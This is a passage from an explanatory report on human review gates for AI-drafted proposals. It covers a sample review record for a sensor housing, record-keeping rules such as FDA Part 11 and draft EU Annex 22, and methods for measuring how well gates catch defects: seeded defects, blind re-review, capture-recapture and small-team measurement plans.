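The reviewers recorded these checks on version 2:

| Gate and reviewer | Relevant knowledge | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity, Ana Ruiz | Technical librarian | Every cited claim against the full text | Whether the paper's results are right |
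| Scientific accuracy, Omar Haddad | Polymer chemist | Test method, and two databases for contrary evidence | Long-term ageing, for lack of data |
| Engineering, Mei Tanaka | Moulding engineer | Frame drawing, slot travel and the path of rainwater | Ice in the slot |
| Verification, Samuel Adeyemi | Test engineer | Test sample, requirement and oven log | Sunlight, rain and frost |

None of the four wrote the prompts or designed the housing. Haddad declared that he had done paid work for the polymer's supplier until 2024.

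Haddad also recorded a dissent. He wanted the laboratory to soak a housing in water before the pilot, because swelling could use up the slot's travel. The polymer paper doesn't report how much the strips swelled. Swelling of 0.2% would add 0.4 millimetres to the 200 millimetres between the bolts. Together with the 0.46 millimetres of summer expansion, that would exceed the slot's 0.7 millimetres. Tanaka replied that hot sun would probably dry the housing, and that technicians could easily replace 20 housings. Ingrid Berg, an arbitrator from outside the project, allowed the pilot on condition that a technician measures the slots after the first wet month. Lindqvist must report the measurements to Berg by 30 September 2027.

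The final entry reads: "Version 2 is accepted for 20 pilot housings on the buyer's test masts. This decision does not support any claim about service life. It expires on 31 May 2028, or earlier if anyone changes the polymer, the frame or the sensor mounting."

An engineer who reads this record after a housing cracks can see that the reviewers had no ageing data and that one of them was worried about water. She can also see that the company withdrew the ten-year claim because it lacked evidence, not because anyone had shown it to be false. If ageing data arrive later, a drafter can propose the claim again in a new version.

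### Record-keeping rules in medicines, data and code

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the best-known legal rules in Title 21, Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers electronic records that companies keep to meet FDA requirements. The current text on eCFR, the government's online edition, calls for secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record what operators do to create, modify or delete records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), a change must not obscure earlier entries.

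A separate rule for signatures, eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Any review record would benefit from stating the signature's meaning, because "review" may mean only that Tanaka read the proposal, whereas "approval" means that she accepts it. But neither this rule nor the audit-trail rule requires a record of why the signer approved, so a company could follow both without recording any reasons.

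The European Union is revising its guidance on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered a revised Annex 11 on computerised systems and a new Annex 22 on AI. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, the consultation ran from July to October 2025, and no final text had appeared by August 2026. A Pharmaceutical Online newsletter still called Annex 22 a draft on 17 November.

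The revised Annex 11 would strengthen requirements for audit trails, electronic signatures and supplier oversight, GMP Publishing reports. Draft Annex 22 requires change control, performance monitoring and procedures for human review "where necessary", according to GMP Compliance's *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* Under the draft, companies also should not use language models in critical manufacturing applications. After many respondents asked for risk-based rules instead of a ban, the European Medicines Agency began to reassess that position and scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Companies can prepare for stricter audit trails, but whether the ban will survive is undecided.

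PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is useful for recording dependencies. It describes entities (such as a paper or a draft), activities (such as drafting or testing) and agents (people, organisations or software), along with the links between them. For the housing, version 2 "was derived from" version 1, and the drafting activity "used" the polymer paper. If a journal retracts that paper, a program can follow the links to every document that relied on it. PROV's core terms don't include approval or the reason for it, so an organisation has to add those itself.

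Code projects often use a much shorter label. LLVM suggests ending a commit message with "Assisted-by:" and the name of the AI tool, as Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions* reports. The label contains no prompt, model version or list of checks, so it can't replace a review record.

### Privacy, time and empty entries

A full record can expose things that people had good reason to keep private, such as a customer's drawings in a prompt or half-formed ideas in a conversation. Eigner and colleagues let the person choose a privacy level before the report is written, for example by deciding whether ideas from a brainstorming session may appear. Another option is to keep the prompt in a restricted store and put only its hash in the shared record. This works for a long document but not for a short item such as a name, because anyone could hash a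 list of likely names and look for a match. Records that nobody can delete may also conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data, which is another reason to keep such data out of the shared record.

Keeping records also takes time. With Paper Pilot's 13 fields for each claim, a proposal with 40 claims needs 520 entries. Even if software fills in most of them, a person who spends two minutes on each claim needs 80 minutes to complete the register. FDA guidance on Part 11 describes concerns that some interpretations of the rule would greatly increase costs without much benefit to public health, particularly for audit trails and record retention.

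The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that demanding, vague disclosure rules have made researchers less open about AI while doing little for reproducibility. This is a serious objection to asking authors to report every use of AI, but it applies less to a review record, because software can produce much of the record and the reviewer needs many of the entries anyway. The level of detail should probably depend on the possible harm. *Disclosure is not documentation* accepts a brief statement for spelling, grammar and minor polishing, and asks for a structured record when AI affects the substance. A company could similarly keep a full claim register only for claims that would matter if they were wrong.

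People who put off keeping records may be unable to complete them accurately. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* warns that researchers who use AI informally at many stages may not be able to reconstruct what they did. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends that an AI system record its important steps as it works, because an explanation produced afterwards may be plausible without describing what the system did. Even a record made during the work doesn't show everything the model computed.

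*Stay traceable* offers prompts that ask the model to write a log at the end of a session, but it also warns that models progressively "forget" earlier instructions in long conversations. A model's summary may therefore leave out early decisions, so the saved conversation is better evidence. Anyone who adds an entry late should give it the date they wrote it. Dates in Git, the most widely used version-control software, don't prove when an entry was made, because users can set them by hand. Sending the hash to someone outside the project on the day of the decision makes backdating much harder.

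The hardest thing to establish from a record is whether the reviewer read the content. A time-stamped approval shows only that someone used Ruiz's account to click a button. If she made 40 approvals in 40 seconds, she can't have read the claims properly. If the approvals are twenty minutes apart, she may have read each claim carefully or been away from her desk. Time spent with a document open is weak evidence for the same reason.

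Notes on specific findings are better evidence. If Ruiz wrote "page 6, six hours, dry air" beside C1, she or somebody else probably found the passage, though she could have copied the note from an AI summary. A manager can check by asking her about a few accepted claims, without the file in front of her: what the source reported and why she accepted the wording.

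## How can an organisation find out whether its gates work?

An organisation can test a gate by giving its reviewers content with known defects, or by having another expert repeat some of their decisions. The number of completed reviews doesn't show how many defects got through. Auditors of company accounts face the same problem, because a manager's signature on a set of figures is little evidence of how carefully the manager read them. Most of the methods and evidence in this section come from financial auditing and software inspection, and don't involve AI.

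### The auditors' three questions

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sets rules for testing "controls". A control is anything a company does to prevent or detect errors in its accounts, including having someone review them. Auditors ask whether a control is well designed, in place and operating as intended. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* defines design and operation, and its *AS 2110* defines "in place".

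| Question | What the auditor determines | What it means at the source-fidelity gate |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | Whether the control could prevent or detect important errors if competent people with enough authority operated it as prescribed | Would the procedure reveal that the polymer test lasted only six hours? |
| Is it in place? | Whether the control exists and the company is using it | Does every AI-drafted proposal reach the reviewer before release? |
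| Does it operate as intended? | Whether the control operates as designed, and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence | Does the reviewer open the papers and notice missing conditions? |

An organisation should check that a gate is well designed and in place before measuring how well it operates. Under the *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), which the US Congress's audit office (GAO) wrote for government agencies, a control can't operate effectively if it is badly designed or not in place. For example, if the procedure requires reviewers to read only abstracts, the organisation should rewrite it before measuring how well reviewers follow it.

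A walkthrough is usually enough to answer the questions about design and use. An auditor follows one transaction from beginning to end, using the same documents as the staff, and questions people at each important step. For the sensor housing, someone would follow one proposal from prompt to release. The legal commentary on Mondaq lists what to trace for each control: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. The trigger is easy to overlook, but a gate for "high-risk" drafts covers only the drafts that somebody has identified as high-risk.

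Finding out whether a gate operates as intended takes more work. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking people is never enough by itself. A manager who wants to know whether the librarian checks sources properly will learn more from rechecking ten claims she has already reviewed than from interviewing her or reading her checklists.

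### Why approval rates and checklists mislead

According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), confirming that a review was signed off provides little or no evidence that the review was effective. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an organisation for public company auditors, repeats the point and says that auditors typically look at how the reviewer identified and investigated significant differences. At a review gate, the equivalent evidence would be the passages the reviewer flagged and what they did about them.

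The usual figures are of little use for judging a gate, as an invented example shows. Two gates each review 200 drafts, 40 of which contain one serious defect. Reviewers at gate A read carefully, while reviewers at gate B fill in the same checklist but reject drafts roughly at random.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed reviews | 200 | 200 |
| Completed checklists | 200 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 82% | 82% |
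| Defective drafts rejected | 28 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 8 of 160 | 29 of 160 |

A manager who sees only the first three rows can't tell the gates apart. Filling in the other two requires knowing which drafts were defective, and ordinary records don't show that. A change in the approval rate is also ambiguous. If it rises from 82% to 95%, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading them.

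The absence of complaints is also weak evidence that a gate works. The PCAOB warns auditors not to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been no errors for it to catch.

### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | Result for gate A |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Defects found ÷ defects present when the content reached the gate | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
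| False rejection rate | Sound items rejected ÷ sound items reviewed | 8 ÷ 160 = 5% |
| Escape rate | Accepted items that still have a defect after the last gate ÷ all accepted items | 12 ÷ 164 = 7.3%, if A is the last gate |
| Reviewer agreement | (Observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | Unknown without a second reviewer |
| Cost per defect found | Total cost of reviewing ÷ defects found | 200 hours ÷ 28 = 7.1 hours, at one hour per draft |

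An organisation should look at the catch rate and the false rejection rate together, because a gate that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. It should also count serious and minor defects separately. Otherwise a reviewer who finds nine spelling mistakes and misses the ten-year lifetime claim will appear to have caught 90% of the defects.

The escape rate depends on the quality of the drafts as well as on the reviewers. If only 4 of the 200 drafts were defective, gate B would let about three of them through. Its escape rate would be 2%, which looks better than gate A's 7.3% even though gate B's reviewers choose at random. The cost per defect can make careful reviewers look worse when drafts improve, because they find fewer defects in the same number of hours.

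Cohen's kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of items at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A low value suggests that the criteria are unclear or that the reviewers differ in skill. A high value doesn't show that the reviewers are right, because two people who both skip the footnotes can miss the same errors and still agree.

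### Seeded defects

To measure the catch rate directly, someone who doesn't review at the gate puts a known defect into a sound draft, records the change and submits the draft to the normal queue. They withdraw it straight after the reviewer's decision so that the defect never reaches a customer. They might delete "in dry air" from the sentence about the polymer to test the source-fidelity gate, or remove the sensor's weight from the test plan to test the verification gate.

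If reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeds, the catch rate is 70%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96. With p = 0.7 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%. With 160 seeds and the same share caught, it would run from about 62% to 77%. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes about four times as many seeds.

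Seeds can also be used to estimate how many real defects remain. If the same reviewers find 35 real defects while catching 70% of the seeds, there were probably about 50 real defects (35 ÷ 0.7), of which about 15 remain. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 70% gives a range of 8 to 29 remaining defects.

This assumes that the seeds are about as hard to find as real defects. Suppose the 40 seeds were 20 wrong numbers, of which reviewers caught 19, and 20 missing conditions, of which they caught 9. Reviewers caught 70% of the seeds, but if four in five real defects are missing conditions, their expected catch rate for real defects is 55% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45%). It is therefore best to model seeds on defects that escaped in the past, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. Some seeds should be gaps rather than errors, like the unsupported subtopics that Jha and colleagues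 built into their drafting benchmark.

Forty seeds in four reports also provide less information than one seed in each of forty reports, because a reviewer who is tired or unfamiliar with the subject may miss all ten seeds in a report. The Wilson interval doesn't account for this.

Reviewers should know that the organisation plants defects, but not when or where. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to make their tests unpredictable by varying them from year to year. Managers should follow Fagan's rule for inspections and never use the results to appraise individuals. Reviewers who fear the results may start rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

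Seeding works for automated checks as well, and the perturbation tests that Eigner and colleagues propose are one form of it.

### Blind re-review

In a re-review, an expert who wasn't involved in the first review judges a random sample of real accepted and rejected items without seeing the original decisions. Mixing the two groups prevents the expert from guessing what the first reviewer decided. The expert needs the exact version that the first reviewer saw, which is one reason to keep rejected drafts.

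Finding no defects in a sample of accepted items doesn't mean that there are none. If the true defect rate were r, the chance of seeing none in n items would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 ÷ n. After 100 accepted items without a defect, the rate could still be about 3%. For a company that accepts 2,000 items a year, that would mean 60 defective ones.

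The company can estimate the catch rate and the false rejection rate without planting test items by sampling both accepted and rejected drafts. Suppose gate A accepts 820 of 1,000 drafts in a year and rejects the other 180.

| | Decisions in the year | Re-reviewed | Defective in the sample | Estimated defective in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 820 | 82 | 6 | 60 |
| Rejected | 180 | 36 | 28 | 140 |

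The gate stopped an estimated 140 of 200 defective drafts, a catch rate of 70%. It also rejected about 40 of 800 sound drafts, a false rejection rate of 5%. These estimates are rough, because one more defect in the sample of accepted drafts would lower the catch rate to about 67%.

The organisation could not calculate either rate without the sample of rejected drafts. Organisations probably often skip this sample because a rejected draft seems to need no more attention, but then a reviewer who wrongly rejects good work will never find out. The sample also shows how drafters experience the gate. Eight of the 36 sampled rejections (22%) were mistakes, even though the gate rejected only 5% of sound drafts.

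The expert makes mistakes too. If the expert catches only 60% of defects and finds none in 100 items, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 5%, rather than 3%. An expert who wrongly flags 5% of sound items will report about five false defects for every 100 sound items checked. So when the expert and the first reviewer disagree, somebody should look at the evidence before counting the disagreement as the reviewer's miss. No expert can recognise a fault that hasn't appeared yet, such as slow ageing of the polymer that nobody has measured.

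### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults reviewers had missed.

Suppose two reviewers independently examine the same report. One finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15 defects, or two thirds. If that reviewer also found two thirds of all the defects, the total is 30. In general,

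total = (first reviewer's defects × second reviewer's defects) ÷ defects in common

The two reviewers found 25 different defects between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. This estimate requires nothing beyond the second review, but it is sensitive to the overlap. With 12 defects in common, the formula gives about two remaining defects, and with eight it gives about ten.

The bigger problem is that reviewers' misses are usually correlated. Suppose a report has 50 defects, and every reviewer catches the easy half but only 20% of the hard half. Each reviewer finds 30. On average, two reviewers will have 26 of these in common and find 34 different defects between them. The formula gives a total of 34.6, so the report looks almost clean when 16 defects remain.

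The software studies found the same bias. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) concludes that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates, though a correction based on experience improved the estimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial. According to *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*, few studies had compared the predictions with the number of defects that remained.

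Few organisations will put four reviewers on one report, so the method is best used as a warning. A high estimate is a good reason to review the report again, but an organisation should not release a report just because the estimate is low. The formula can also overestimate the number of defects if the reviewers look for different things. A source-fidelity reviewer and an engineer might find no defects in common, and the formula would then divide by zero. An organisation should therefore use it only for reviewers at the same gate.

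### Comparing two gate designs

To test whether a change improves a gate, a company can assign drafts at random to the old design or the new one. For example, half the drafts might go to reviewers who see the AI system's explanation and half to reviewers who don't. Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups receive similar drafts. The company should decide beforehand which measure will determine whether the new design is better, and include the same kinds of seeds in both groups.

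Software researchers have tested code inspections by randomly assigning one, two or four reviewers to each team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams made a significant difference to the share of defects found, but some combinations took far longer. A company might have expected more reviewers or teams to find more defects, which is a good reason to test a change before making it permanent.

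Small trials can easily miss a useful improvement. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeds under the old design and 34 of 40 under the new one, the rate rises from 70% to 85%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 33 percentage points. A trial needs about 120 seeds for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement. For a jump from 40% to 80%, 20 to 25 seeds for each design would be enough.

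Some changes can't be randomised draft by draft, because a reviewer who has learned to look for missing test conditions won't forget it for the next draft. Instead, teams can switch to the new design one at a time, in random order. At each stage, the company compares the teams that have switched with those that haven't. This comparison helps the company avoid mistaking an outside change for an effect of the gate. If a better AI model arrives in March, it will improve the drafts of both groups, but a company that only compared February with April would credit the new gate for the improvement.

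Neither design solves the problem of late faults. A three-month trial might show equal return rates for two groups of sensor housings, even if the housings in one group will crack in their third winter. The company should record which design each item went through and keep counting faults after the trial ends. Until those later counts are available, seeds and expert re-review are better guides than return rates.

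### What software inspections have caught

Reported catch rates for software inspection are fairly high. Fagan's figure of 82% at Aetna excludes any errors still undiscovered after six months of use. If there were as many of these as unit testing found, the true catch rate was about 70%.

According to IfSQ's *Why should you inspect software?*, design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70% of the defects in a product. This is weak evidence, because the page promotes inspection and summarises other people's research. The figure covers two rounds of review, so if each round caught 45% of the defects that reached it, the two together would remove about 70%.

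IfSQ also reports that a Microsoft division took three hours to find and fix a defect by inspection and 12 hours by testing, and that code inspection at a NASA laboratory found 20% to 60% more errors than testing. These figures support inspecting code, but they don't give catch rates, because nobody knows how many errors both methods missed. Testing could also have taken longer partly because inspection came first and removed the easy defects, leaving testers with the hard ones.

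Recent results for AI-written code are lower than Fagan's and vary more. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. The gap is probably due as much to differences in the defects as to skill, since Fagan counted every error, not only those that automated checks would miss.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues combined most of the published inspection data into an industry-wide benchmark, because organisations found it difficult to judge their own inspections (*Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks*). An external benchmark is useful as a rough check, but a company that reviews AI-drafted proposals shouldn't adopt a figure from human-written software as its own catch rate, because its reviewers and defects are different.

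The two most detailed recent proposals for several human decision points, Paper Pilot and the procedure by Eigner and colleagues, still have no measured catch rate. Jha and colleagues plan to compare the AI system's labels for claims with the manuscript owner's decisions, and suggest that repeated disagreements could show that the model has become too lenient. This comparison would miss any error that both the model and the owner accept.

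### A measurement plan for a small team

A team that reviews about ten AI-drafted items a week can't measure four gates thoroughly at once, so it should begin with the gate where a missed defect would do the most harm. An item can be a single claim at the source-fidelity gate, or a whole design or code change at the engineering gate.

| Task | Amount | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | One item, from the prompt to its release | Once a year, and after any major change |
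| Seeded defects | 10, each in a different item | Every quarter |
| Blind re-review of accepted items | 25, chosen at random | Every quarter |
| Blind re-review of rejected items | 10, chosen at random, or all if there are fewer | Every quarter |
| Record of faults found after release | Every fault | As people report them |

At 20 minutes per seed and 15 minutes per re-reviewed item, this takes about 12 hours a quarter. Engineering items will take longer, and a team that can't spare the time can re-review fewer of them and accept a wider uncertainty range. Small teams often lack a spare expert, so two teams could re-review each other's work. Because small organisations find it hard to separate duties, GAO likewise suggests that they review randomly selected transactions and their supporting documents.

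The team should file each late fault under the item's acceptance date. If a housing accepted in 2027 cracks in 2030, the crack is evidence about the gate as it was in 2027. The team should start a new count when the reviewers, the procedure or the AI model change substantially. GAO applies the same rule to controls that change during the period under evaluation.

Before the first test, the team chooses a target catch rate. With a target of 80%, it could use these rules:

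| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer of the 10 seeds caught in any quarter | Look for the cause immediately |
| 27 or fewer of 40 seeds caught | Change the gate |
| 28 to 36 of 40 seeds caught | Keep testing, and see which kinds of seed the reviewers missed |
| 37 or more of 40 seeds caught | Keep the gate, and consider testing another one |
| A serious defect in an accepted item | Find out which gate should have caught it, and correct similar items |
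| 10 or more of 40 rejected items were sound | Clarify the no-pass criteria |

The limits for 40 seeds come from the Wilson interval. With 27 caught, the whole interval lies just below 80%, and with 37 caught it lies just above. The early warning requires less evidence. A gate with a true catch rate of 80% would miss at least half of ten seeds about 3% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm over four quarters is roughly one in eight. That is acceptable because the first response is only to look at the missed seeds. PCAOB also accepts less evidence for concluding that a control isn't working than for concluding that it is.

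The team should decide what to change based on which seeded errors reviewers miss. If reviewers notice wrong numbers but miss omitted conditions, they could list the conditions in the source before reading the draft. If they miss everything in the last hour of the day, the team should reduce reviewers' workload.

Merging two gates makes sense if one person has the knowledge for both and the gates find nearly the same defects. The team can test this by sending the same 40 seeds through each gate separately. If each gate catches no more than two that the other misses, merging them would probably lose little. But even with a result of two out of 40, the true share of defects that one gate catches and the other misses could be as high as about 17%, so this is not enough evidence when a missed defect could injure someone. A reviewer with two questions may also answer both less well, as Fagan warned,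 so the team should repeat the seeded test after the merger.

If a gate hasn't rejected anything for a year, there may have been no defective items, or its reviewers may be missing them. If the reviewers catch few planted defects, the team should repair the gate rather than drop it. If they catch at least 37 of 40, and a second review of 100 accepted items finds no defects, defects of the planted kind are probably rare. If the gate reviewed 500 items that year and catches at least 80% of defects, finding none implies that fewer than about 0.75% of the items were defective, or at most about four that year.

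The team then has to decide whether it can accept those four. GAO doesn't accept cost alone as a reason to do without controls, and under PCAOB rules another control compensates for a weak one only if it is precise enough to catch the same errors. The team could tolerate four clumsy sentences a year on the sensor's help page, so it could replace that gate with a monthly spot check. It should keep the engineering gate, even if that gate goes for years without rejecting a design, because four housings a year that let water reach a lithium battery would be unacceptable.
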